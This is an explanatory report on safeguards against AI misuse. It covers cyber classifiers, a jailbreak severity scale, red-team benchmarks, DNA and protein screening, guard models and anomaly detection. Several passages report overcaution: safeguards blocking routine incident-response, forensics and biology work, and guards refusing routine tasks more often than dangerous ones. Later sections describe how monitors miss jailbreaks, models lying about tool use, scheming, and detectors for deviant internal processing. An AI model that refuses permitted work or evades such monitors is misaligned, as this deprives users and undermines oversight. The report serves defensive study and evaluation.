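Complaints about blocked work had started at launch. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security publication CSO that in his first tests Fable had diverted routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response as a benign use, so at least some of these diversions were mistakes. CSO suggested that if other testers saw the same thing, the classifiers might be detecting the subject of cybersecurity without distinguishing harmless work from attacks.

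Anthropic conceded much of this at launch. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives. The September update was a substantial step, with roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session, but the company had already lost some goodwill over the problem. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

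Other security professionals doubted that the safeguards would be enough. Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, quotes Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, who saw the guardrails as an admission that developers don't fully trust their own models. Douglas McKee of Rapid7, another security company, wanted Anthropic to keep expanding vetted defenders' access to Mythos. The two positions are compatible, because defenders have more reason to want these tools early if determined attackers will eventually get comparable ones anyway.

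Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes security products from partner companies that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of suggested patches. These products give defenders some of the model's benefit without direct access to it, and users have no way to ask for an exploit.

This avoids much of the difficulty of judging intent from a conversation. But such a product still needs a way to confirm that its customers are entitled to scan the code they submit, because a list of unpatched flaws in someone else's software would be useful to an attacker.

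### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When Amazon's report appeared, the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is developing a draft scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

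A jailbreak gets separate scores for capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Their sum sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

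Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a valuable new ability, so the jailbreak would rate as more severe. If someone used a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain would be zero.

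The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the related point, about setting risk thresholds, that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A CJS rating can therefore fall without the world becoming safer. If a freely downloadable model becomes able to write a dangerous exploit, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Fable becomes less severe on this scale, even though attackers can now do more damage. The scale measures what a provider would gain by fixing the jailbreak, which is useful for setting priorities but not for estimating the total danger.

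The scale also builds in the argument Anthropic made in June. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would get a very low rating, perhaps CJS-0. Amazon's part in the drafting makes this less one-sided, but a government might reasonably give more weight than the scale does to the fact that someone got past the safeguards at all.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to provide round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

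### Scale's test of whole models

In November 2026, Oathout and colleagues published results from a test that Scale had run on six models in September. The test used 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

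The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed-weight model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1% (fewer than 19 prompts).

Scale tested whole models, so the results don't isolate the effect of a monitor. A closed model might score well because it learned to refuse, because a classifier blocked the answer, or both. The open-weight model may have had no outside filter, which would explain part of the gap. The test also used single messages, so it can't capture an attack spread over a long conversation. The judge assessed what the answers offered but didn't show that the code would work. Scale recommends testing models as coding agents and having experts examine what they build.

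Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing to explain a tool like a port scanner, which finds the open entry points on a network, protects nobody. The developer who asked loses help, and an attacker can use a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for basic tools, which open-weight models can explain well, but much less so for the exploits that Mythos can write and weaker models can't, because attackers don't yet have an alternative.

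A model can also achieve a low violation rate by being too cautious, since one that refused every prompt would score 0%. Scale therefore writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses all four fails this check, even though it has committed no violations.

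## Recognising pathogen sequences and dangerous biology requests

Biological sequences have nothing like the names and comments that often hint at what source code does. Biologists write DNA using four letters and proteins using 20, one for each common amino acid. A protein can be hundreds of letters long, and its effect depends largely on how the chain folds, which nobody can tell by looking at the letters.

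Monitoring for biological misuse involves two detection problems. The first is recognising when a user asks for dangerous help in ordinary language, which a classifier can learn to do by training on similar requests. The second is working out what a sequence encodes, since a file, tool call or answer may contain one. A classifier trained only on language may handle the first problem well and be almost useless for the second.

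In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. They gave 32 language models 631 prompts, each asking for the sequence of a protein toxin, and ran three automatic checks on the answers: whether the model complied, whether the answer contained a plausible protein sequence, and whether a prediction program classed that sequence as toxic. An answer counted as hazardous only if it met all three criteria.

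The model with the worst result produced 631 answers, of which 320 (50.7%) were hazardous. The team then showed all 631 to five language models and asked them to pick out the genuine biosecurity threats. Four of the models each found at most four of the 320, while the best found 56 (17.5%) and raised 49 false alarms. Most of the five could still tell reliably whether the model had complied with the request, which only requires understanding language.

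The comparison is slightly biased against the judges. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic, and a cautious biologist might also decline to call a protein a genuine threat based only on a computer's prediction. More capable models have also come out since the test, but a provider would still need strong evidence before relying on a general language model to read sequences.

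### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order have much more experience with this problem. A laboratory sends them a sequence, and they ship the physical DNA within days. Someone who has designed a dangerous protein on a computer would normally still need that DNA, so their screening can also stop misuse that an AI provider has missed.

*Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) uses interviews with 18 organisations in the industry to describe how companies usually screen DNA orders. The company first checks who the customer is and whether they belong to an organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", taken mainly from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the order's closest match is on the list, a person reviews it. Before accepting or cancelling the order, the company may ask the customer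 for an export licence, or for proof that they have a legitimate purpose and can handle the material safely.

Governments mostly regulate named organisms and toxins. The main US list has 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Whoever compiles a list of sequences therefore has to decide which of each organism's sequences matter. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, took on this job and in 2025 spun out a separate group to do it with outside experts.

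These decisions strongly affect how much gets flagged. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* (2024) found that including dangerous sequences from outside the US list produced 4.5 times as many flags in its data. The similarity threshold mattered more than any other setting tested.

The available tools mostly give the same results on standard cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test organised by the US standards agency, in which every tool had a sensitivity (recall) above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. When one tool's result differed from the others, it was often because its developers defined a sequence of concern differently.

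### Why harmless orders trigger alarms

All living things need genes for routine jobs such as copying DNA and producing energy, and related organisms often have nearly identical versions of them. If a laboratory orders a gene that helps a bacterium digest sugar, and the closest match comes from a regulated bacterium, screening software may flag the order even though the gene has nothing to do with disease.

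*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) estimates that companies flag about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. At three hours per flag, a company with 100,000 orders would need 15,000 hours to review its 5,000 flags. Hardly any of the flagged orders would come from an attacker. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, quoted in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

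In some of these cases, the sequence check is right to flag the order. A vaccine laboratory may have ordered part of a controlled virus and be entitled to it, so the DNA company has to rely on the customer check to decide whether to fill the order. AI providers have the same difficulty distinguishing a virologist from an attacker, but they usually know much less about their customers than a DNA company does.

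Better lists of sequences to screen for can reduce the number of reviews. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free automated screening service. Its developers cut controlled sequences into short overlapping pieces and add some predicted variants. They then delete every piece that also occurs in an unregulated sequence. An order triggers an alert only if it contains an exact match to one of the remaining pieces, so a gene that many harmless organisms share should pass.

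Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China, and reported that it very rarely flagged harmless sequences. They argue that such precise matching makes expert review unnecessary. The service also compares sequences in encrypted form, so a DNA company can use it without revealing its customers' orders.

### Similarity and function

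Comparing sequences is useful because proteins with similar sequences usually do similar things. But a protein can resemble one from a pathogen and be harmless, and two proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and do the same job. Microsoft compares the second case to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), who include developers of several screening tools, want screening to predict what a protein does. They don't propose abandoning sequence similarity, and some tools already combine it with elements of function prediction.

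Abel and colleagues argue that screening only needs to determine whether a protein can be ruled out as having one particular harmful function. This is a narrower problem than predicting the function of any protein, which would be extremely hard. A small specialist model could classify a protein as clear, as probably having the function, or as uncertain, and people would review the proteins in the last two groups. They would start with protein toxins, whose workings scientists understand relatively well, and leave more complicated aspects of disease until later.

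Abel and colleagues argue that this is possible because so few sequences work at all. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 10^11 may succeed. A protein has to fold stably and have the right chemical groups in the right places, and a model could learn the patterns that these requirements produce. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether a model would recognise these patterns in a protein unlike any in its training data.

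False alarms could also add up across specialist models. If a company used 100 of them, and each independently flagged 0.1% of harmless orders, together they would flag 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is nearly twice the present burden. Abel and colleagues suggest that an intermediate approach could combine predictions of several properties into one profile. They also want strict control over training data for the more dangerous functions, because a detailed record of which changes leave a protein harmful would help an attacker.

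### AI-redesigned proteins and the repair of the tools

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from across the screening industry, published a test of this weakness in the journal *Science*. They used AI design tools to generate roughly 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through screening software. Science News reports that the software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. After the developers patched their tools, about 3% of the variants still went undetected.

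The team treated the discovery much as security researchers treat a newly found software flaw, working confidentially with DNA companies and software developers on fixes before publishing. According to Microsoft's account, it did so partly on the advice of the company's cybersecurity staff.

The test was run entirely on computers, so it couldn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would still be harmful. In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) studied that question in the laboratory with harmless proteins and concluded that the design tools in common use in early 2024 could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein. The original weakness was therefore probably less dangerous than the number of missed designs suggests, at least with the tools of that time.

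*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave four patched tools a harder test, using short pieces of 5,505 hazardous sequences, nearly all of them redesigned, and of 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools did well without further changes. The third missed too many hazardous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better.

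The tools' scores on short pieces still varied, from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The test favoured the tools because all the redesigned sequences came from a set that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. It shows that a tool that recognises a whole redesigned protein can often recognise a piece of it, but it provides little evidence about proteins the tools had missed when whole.

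Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched tools work against the design tools now in wide use, but expect the patched tools to become less effective as AI design improves. In July 2026 they said that no screening system based on predicted function was ready for operational use. They also doubted that a short piece of a heavily redesigned protein contains enough information to reveal its function. If it doesn't, a reviewer would need to know about the customer and their other orders.

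### Filtering the request instead of the sequence

An AI provider could in principle run the biological checks on every sequence its models generate. Quan and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation to do in real time, since their own checks include predicting each protein's structure. That objection is weaker for offline monitoring. For live use, they built BioSafe-Guard, a classifier that takes only the request as input.

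They had good reason not to rely on the models' own refusals. Of the 32 models, 20 refused fewer than 5% of the toxin requests, and only five refused more than 90%. The share of hazardous answers ranged from zero to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. This share was almost uncorrelated with how often a model refused.

Ten models refused no requests, yet their hazard rates ranged from zero to 24.4%. The models with low rates mostly seem to have been safe because they couldn't write a convincing protein sequence. A provider that tracks only refusals would not notice if an upgrade gave such a model that ability.

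BioSafe-Guard is a small language model (340 million parameters) pretrained on biomedical papers. After further training on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts, it blocked 624 of the 631 test prompts (98.9%) and three of 300 harmless ones. With the classifier in place, the hazard rate fell to at most 0.5% for each of the 32 models.

The 32 successes in that last result follow almost entirely from one, because the classifier does not check the model's answer and so blocks the same 624 prompts whichever model it protects. The other seven reach the model, and at most three of them led to a hazardous answer, which is 0.48% of all 631 prompts.

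General-purpose guard models did worse. One with 8 billion parameters cut the highest hazard rate from 50.7% to 7.4% but also blocked 11.3% of the harmless protein prompts.

### How far 600 examples can generalise

The training and test prompts have no proteins in common, but a language model wrote both sets by expanding entries from the same public database, using the same procedure. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise toxin prompts written this way, and a real user would phrase the request differently.

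Quan and colleagues tested BioSafe-Guard on four sets of 50 reworded prompts, and it caught between 80% and 96%, depending on the set. With only 50 prompts per set, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from about 67% to 89%. Detection rates for the general-purpose guards fell much further, to zero in some sets. These results suggest that BioSafe-Guard learned more than the original wording, though a determined user would probably get past it more often than the headline result implies.

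A comparison with a second classifier shows that a narrow test can be misleading. The team trained another model of the same size on the same 600 prompts, but this one had been pretrained on general text instead of biomedical papers. It blocked 97.5% of the toxin prompts and only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts, so on this test it looked nearly as good as the first classifier.

The team then gave a strong model a biology exam with each classifier screening the questions. The model's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5% with the general-text classifier, presumably because it blocked so many ordinary questions, but only to 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard. Testing on the harmless protein prompts alone would not have revealed this difference. A small training set was enough for BioSafe-Guard because its underlying model had already learned a lot of biology.

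The classifier's remaining errors may be hard to remove with more data. The missed prompts and the false alarms both involved proteins with well-established legitimate uses, and the team expects any classifier that reads only the request to have difficulty with requests about such proteins. The team suggests also using the rest of the conversation as input, adding a biological check on the output, or both.

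If one protein-design request in 10,000 were for a toxin, about 1% of BioSafe-Guard's flags would be correct. The benchmark also covers only protein toxins, so it doesn't test whether the classifier would recognise other dangerous requests, such as questions about viruses. Those would need their own examples and tests.

### Open guards on research tasks

Many companies will use a ready-made guard instead of training their own. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tests six guards whose parameters anyone can download. LatchBio started the test after the French developer Mistral released a guard called Shieldstral without publishing results on major biosecurity tasks.

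LatchBio used 33 tasks with a concealed or dual-use danger and 40 routine research tasks. It pasted the data files, including raw sequences, into each prompt because the guards can't open files or run software. Each guard judged every task three times, and LatchBio used the majority verdict.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
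| Shieldstral at its strictest setting | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A guard that flagged tasks at random would have roughly the same figure in both columns. Llama Guard 4 did somewhat better than that, and the other three did not. Given one dangerous and one routine task, Shieldstral rated the dangerous one higher only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful here.

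The guards seemed to react to the names of diseases. Four of the six refused a task about a diagnostic test for Ebola, which Llama Guard 4 labelled "code interpreter abuse". Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction, which includes biological ones, 34 times to routine work and three times to dangerous tasks. When it caught a dangerous task, it was usually because the prompt contained code or a data file. Such a guard could easily miss the same danger described in plain text.

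Raw sequences could also make a guard fail to return a usable verdict. WildGuard, which normally classifies requests as harmful or not, sometimes repeated a meaningless phrase or produced made-up DNA sequences instead. A company using such a guard needs to decide how to handle a request when this happens, since letting it through would leave the user unmonitored.

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a policy written by the customer. LatchBio gave both a biosecurity policy, but it didn't help much. gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, which usually addressed whether a task was dual-use. It then concluded that the task was harmless in 84% of its attempts at the dangerous tasks. Considering dual use was not enough when judging it required analysing the attached data.

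Most of the guards were trained for very different tasks. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 4's 76% catch rate runs from about 59% to 87%. LatchBio tested the guards alone, whereas a large provider would combine several safeguards. But when LatchBio earlier tested complete commercial systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of them tended to refuse routine tasks more often than dangerous ones.

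### Tracking refusals with BioTIER

The evidence is better for questions in ordinary language. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the organisation's public tracker, which tests complete AI systems on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

| Type of prompt | Number | Intended response |
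|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to the line | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, released between 2022 and 2026. On the first two types of prompt combined, the least cautious model refused under 10% and the most cautious almost 100%. The most cautious open-weight model refused less than half. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless biology prompts, and the lowest answer rate was 75%.

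This seems to contradict LatchBio, which found that excessive refusals were common, but the two tests are very different. BioTIER consists of questions, while LatchBio's tasks came with data files and required real research work. BioTIER also includes many older and smaller models that rarely refuse anything. A provider whose customers include working biologists would learn more about its false alarms from something like LatchBio's routine tasks.

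SecureBio also found that the most cautious models mainly made mistakes near the line between harmless and dangerous biology, rather than refusing biology requests indiscriminately. If that is right, a more precise written policy should help.

A model's scores can change under the same name. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a block outside the model, and it did no worse on harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. Developers adjust these safeguards between releases, as Anthropic did when it relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, so a launch-day evaluation may soon be out of date.

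BioTIER counts refusals but doesn't yet grade the answers, so a model that complies with a useless or wrong answer looks as dangerous as one that gives expert help. SecureBio plans to add grading, along with tests of jailbreaks and of other languages.

### When an agent runs the biology tools

The cases so far involve dangerous material in a request or an answer, but an AI agent can also operate specialised biology software, such as programs that design proteins or predict the effects of a genetic change. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) explains why this makes monitoring harder.

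Many of these programs need an expert to choose them, prepare their input and interpret their output. Agents can increasingly do this for the user, which makes existing abilities available to more people. The Forum also worries that agents could help experts do more, by combining several tools and improving a design over many rounds.

Suppose a user attaches a file and asks an agent to make the protein in it more stable. The agent picks a design program, writes a script to run it, compares the results and tries again. The user's message could be innocent, and at the end the agent might report only that the job is done. To find out what the protein is, a monitor would have to examine the file or the input to the design program.

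The Forum recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because the signs of misuse may be spread across tool calls, code, data access and the order of steps. OpenAI already checked tool calls in ChatGPT agent, but recognising biological danger in them requires training examples, which the Forum says may be hard to find. For riskier work, the Forum suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review.

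The biology tools themselves provide little protection. CSIS, a US policy research institute, reports that only a handful of biological design tools have built-in safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), likewise says that most people can use powerful biological models without encountering any guardrails. NTI has built a prototype that screens requests to one kind of tool, used to design proteins that bind to other proteins. It chose this narrow use to show that the idea works before extending it to other tools.

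The Forum says safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough because an agent may ignore or get around them. It wants developers to coordinate protections across the model, the software that runs the agent, the biology tools and the computers they run on. An AI company can monitor how its own agents use biology programs, even though it can't monitor every such program itself.

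## Detecting misuse that no category describes

A classifier for biology won't flag a new kind of cyberattack, and a list of dangerous proteins can't include one that nobody has thought of. Anomaly detection in the strict sense, which flags departures from normal traffic, is meant to catch such cases.

In the 2021 research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using anomaly detection against AI misuse. They argued that malicious users have good reason to try new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to spot. A detector that finds an anomaly could switch the system to a fail-safe policy and ask a person to review the case.

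They also noted that a detector with many false alarms would wear out its operators, and that malicious users might use AI to avoid detection. Detectors were also poor at recognising new kinds of anomalies, and those built for large images still couldn't reliably flag random noise as unusual.

### Measuring distance from normal traffic

The provider collects traffic that it believes is harmless and turns each conversation into a list of numbers, called features. These might be simple counts, the main model's activations, or an embedding, which a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. The provider then works out which values are typical, scores each new conversation by its distance from the typical values, and has someone review the outliers.

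A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the column of features for the new conversation, and μ is the column of their averages in normal traffic. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the raised T turns a column into a row so the multiplication gives a single number.

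Suppose a provider uses two features, the number of messages in a conversation and the number of tool calls. In normal traffic, the averages are 10 messages and 20 tool calls, with standard deviations of 4 and 10. Longer conversations usually have more tool calls, and the correlation is 0.8. The covariance matrix Σ therefore has variances of 16 and 100, and a covariance of 0.8 × 4 × 10, or 32.

Conversation A has 18 messages, 8 above average, and 40 tool calls, 20 above average. Its squared distance is (100 × 8² − 2 × 32 × 8 × 20 + 16 × 20²) / (16 × 100 − 32²), or about 4.4, so its distance is about 2.1. Conversation B also has 40 tool calls but only 2 messages, 8 below average. This changes the sign of the middle term, which raises the squared distance to 40 and the distance to about 6.3.

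Conversations A and B are both two standard deviations from the average on each feature. But A has many messages and many tool calls, which is a common combination, while B has very few messages and many tool calls, which is rare. A method that ignored the correlation between the two features would give both conversations the same score.

Accounting for correlations can make a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. They measured success by AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ordinary straight-line distance achieved 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, achieved 0.944.

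Other standard scores use different ideas of what is unusual:

- Density scores depend on how many normal items lie close to the new one. A well-known example, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded an item's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are.
- Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on normal conversations predicts the new text.
- Reconstruction error measures how much an item changes when a program compresses it to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Programs tend to rebuild unfamiliar items poorly.
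- Low classifier confidence may mean that an item belongs to none of the known categories, although classifiers are often confidently wrong about new kinds of data.

Some systems use these scores but also learn from examples of harm. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, measures Mahalanobis distance from both malicious and harmless examples, so it isn't strictly anomaly detection.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

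Conversation B could easily come from someone who asked an agent to tidy up 40 spreadsheets. A would-be attacker whose conversation had 10 messages and 20 tool calls would get a distance of zero. Better features can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but the score still measures how rare a conversation is rather than how harmful it is.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing guards are hard to test on something new to them because their makers have trained them on so many kinds of harm. The team therefore trained its own guards on a restricted set of examples and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set.

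Only one of the seven, jailbreaks, involves misuse by users. The rest are failures of the model, such as lying about a tool it has used or writing insecure code. The team added each anomaly score to the guard's score, giving the anomaly score as much weight as possible without reducing the guard's recall on familiar harmful conversations, and then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

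| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Insecure code caught | Average over all seven failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 46.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 61.1% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both scores | 70.0% | 0.6% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The gain on jailbreaks is substantial. Anomaly detection also seems to require little compute, since in another comparison a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with anomaly scores did at least as well on average as a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them.

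The last column shows false alarms on harmless conversations that the team machine-translated into Swahili, which the detectors had not seen in training. The Mahalanobis score falsely flagged nearly all of them. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the average recall. A provider can therefore fix this kind of false alarm easily, but only after someone has noticed it and checked that the conversations are harmless. Providers will need to keep doing this because users keep finding new harmless uses for a model.

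Insecure code shows the opposite problem, because none of the methods caught even 2% of it. A few anomalous words in a long prompt barely change its perplexity or the score from a probe that averages over the prompt.

An alternative to anomaly detection is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues found that this helped with some new kinds, such as scheming, but made little difference to most. That is a reason to keep working on anomaly detection despite its modest results.

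Ganguly and colleagues trained a detector, T3, on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful examples. It uses three embedding models to compare each new text with its nearest neighbours among those prompts. On six sets of toxic and hateful text, the better version could catch 95% of the harmful items with false-positive rates between 2% and 19%. On five of six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, catching 95% required false-positive rates between 45% and 88%.

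Hateful comments differ from ordinary chatbot instructions in wording and tone, but a harmful request can differ only in its aim. Even the good results may overstate how well T3 detects harmful text. The safe and harmful texts in each test came from different collections, so T3 could have scored well partly by telling the collections apart.

Some detectors look for unusual processing inside the model instead. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one that tracks which harmless prompts a new prompt most resembles at each layer of the model. Trained only on harmless prompts, it reached an average AUROC of 0.94 against ten types of jailbreak on Llama 2, a small and now very old model. But the method relies on jailbreaks causing unusual activity, and a plain question that the model would answer without a jailbreak might cause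 none, even if the answer is dangerous.

### Why anomaly detection disappointed network security

By 2010, security researchers had worked on anomaly detection for more than two decades, but hardly anyone used it on working networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why in their paper that year, *Outside the Closed World*. The title refers to an assumption behind most machine learning, that new data will resemble the training data. Xu and Ding note in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that this assumption often fails in practice.

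Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter works well because it learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has only normal examples to learn from, and they would have to cover everything normal for the method to work properly.

Errors also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Normal network traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation, so many outliers are harmless. An alarm shows the analyst that something is unusual but not what it means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

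They added that researchers could hardly measure progress, because organisations rarely share real traffic and the best-known public datasets were about a decade old. They advised giving a detector a narrow, well-understood target and finding out why it raises its alarms. This advice is hard to follow when using anomaly detection to find unforeseen misuse, because nobody knows the target in advance.

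All these problems apply to AI traffic, where the variety of normal use is probably an even bigger problem. But language models help with the semantic gap, because they can read a flagged conversation and explain what is odd about it, which no tool could do in 2010.

The security company Sophos used language models in this way but used anomaly detection differently. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron describe a project on command lines, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anomaly detection had produced too many false alarms when they used it to find malicious commands, so they used it instead to find unusual harmless ones, which a classifier could then learn from.

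Every day in January 2025, the system searched about 50 million distinct commands for anomalies, using three methods. The first measured each command's distance from the centre of the nearest group of commands, and the second measured reconstruction error. The third, an isolation forest, split the data at random and flagged commands that ended up alone after only a few splits. The system removed near-duplicates, and OpenAI's o3-mini model labelled the remaining commands as harmless or malicious. Experts checked a week of these labels and found that almost every command labelled harmless was harmless.

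Adding these harmless commands to the training data raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.89 on a hard test that experts had labelled from real incidents. A version that used fewer resources by sampling 4 million commands a day reached 0.81. The gain was smaller for a classifier trained on labels from simple pattern-matching rules, which improved only from 0.71 to 0.77, and the sampled version didn't help it at all.

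This fits what Sommer and Paxson would have predicted. A classifier trained on both malicious and benign commands makes the final decision, and a mistake by the anomaly detector adds only a little labelling work. But the classifier still recognises only malicious commands that resemble those it learned from, so Sophos improved its detection of known dangers without solving the problem of unknown ones.

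### Looking for anomalies inside "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection searches a model's internal activity for signs that it is producing an answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models deliberately given a second way of answering.

They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other topics. Each prompt included a character's name. For one group of names, represented by "Alice", the models learned to answer correctly. For another group, represented by "Bob", they learned to apply a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The detector had to tell when a model was using the faulty rule.

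The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names and were then tested on hard questions with both kinds of name. None of the test names had appeared in the detectors' training data. This mattered because an earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Most of the tasks became harder with more names.

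The team tried many combinations of features and scores. The features included the model's activations, estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer, and the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components. The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor.

| Detector using activations | Average AUROC, Mistral | Average AUROC, Llama |
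|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |

Results varied widely around these averages. On most arithmetic tasks, at least one detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 or very close to it. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average detector was no better than guessing for either model. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although an accidental imbalance between the training and test answers makes those results hard to interpret. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

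Combining detectors that use activations would probably add little, because they nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, for example, had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on each part's effect on the answer were more independent, but simply adding them to the others didn't improve the results.

Some of Llama's poor results came from tasks on which it had barely learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. Detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. It would be worrying if detection tended to get worse as models became more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

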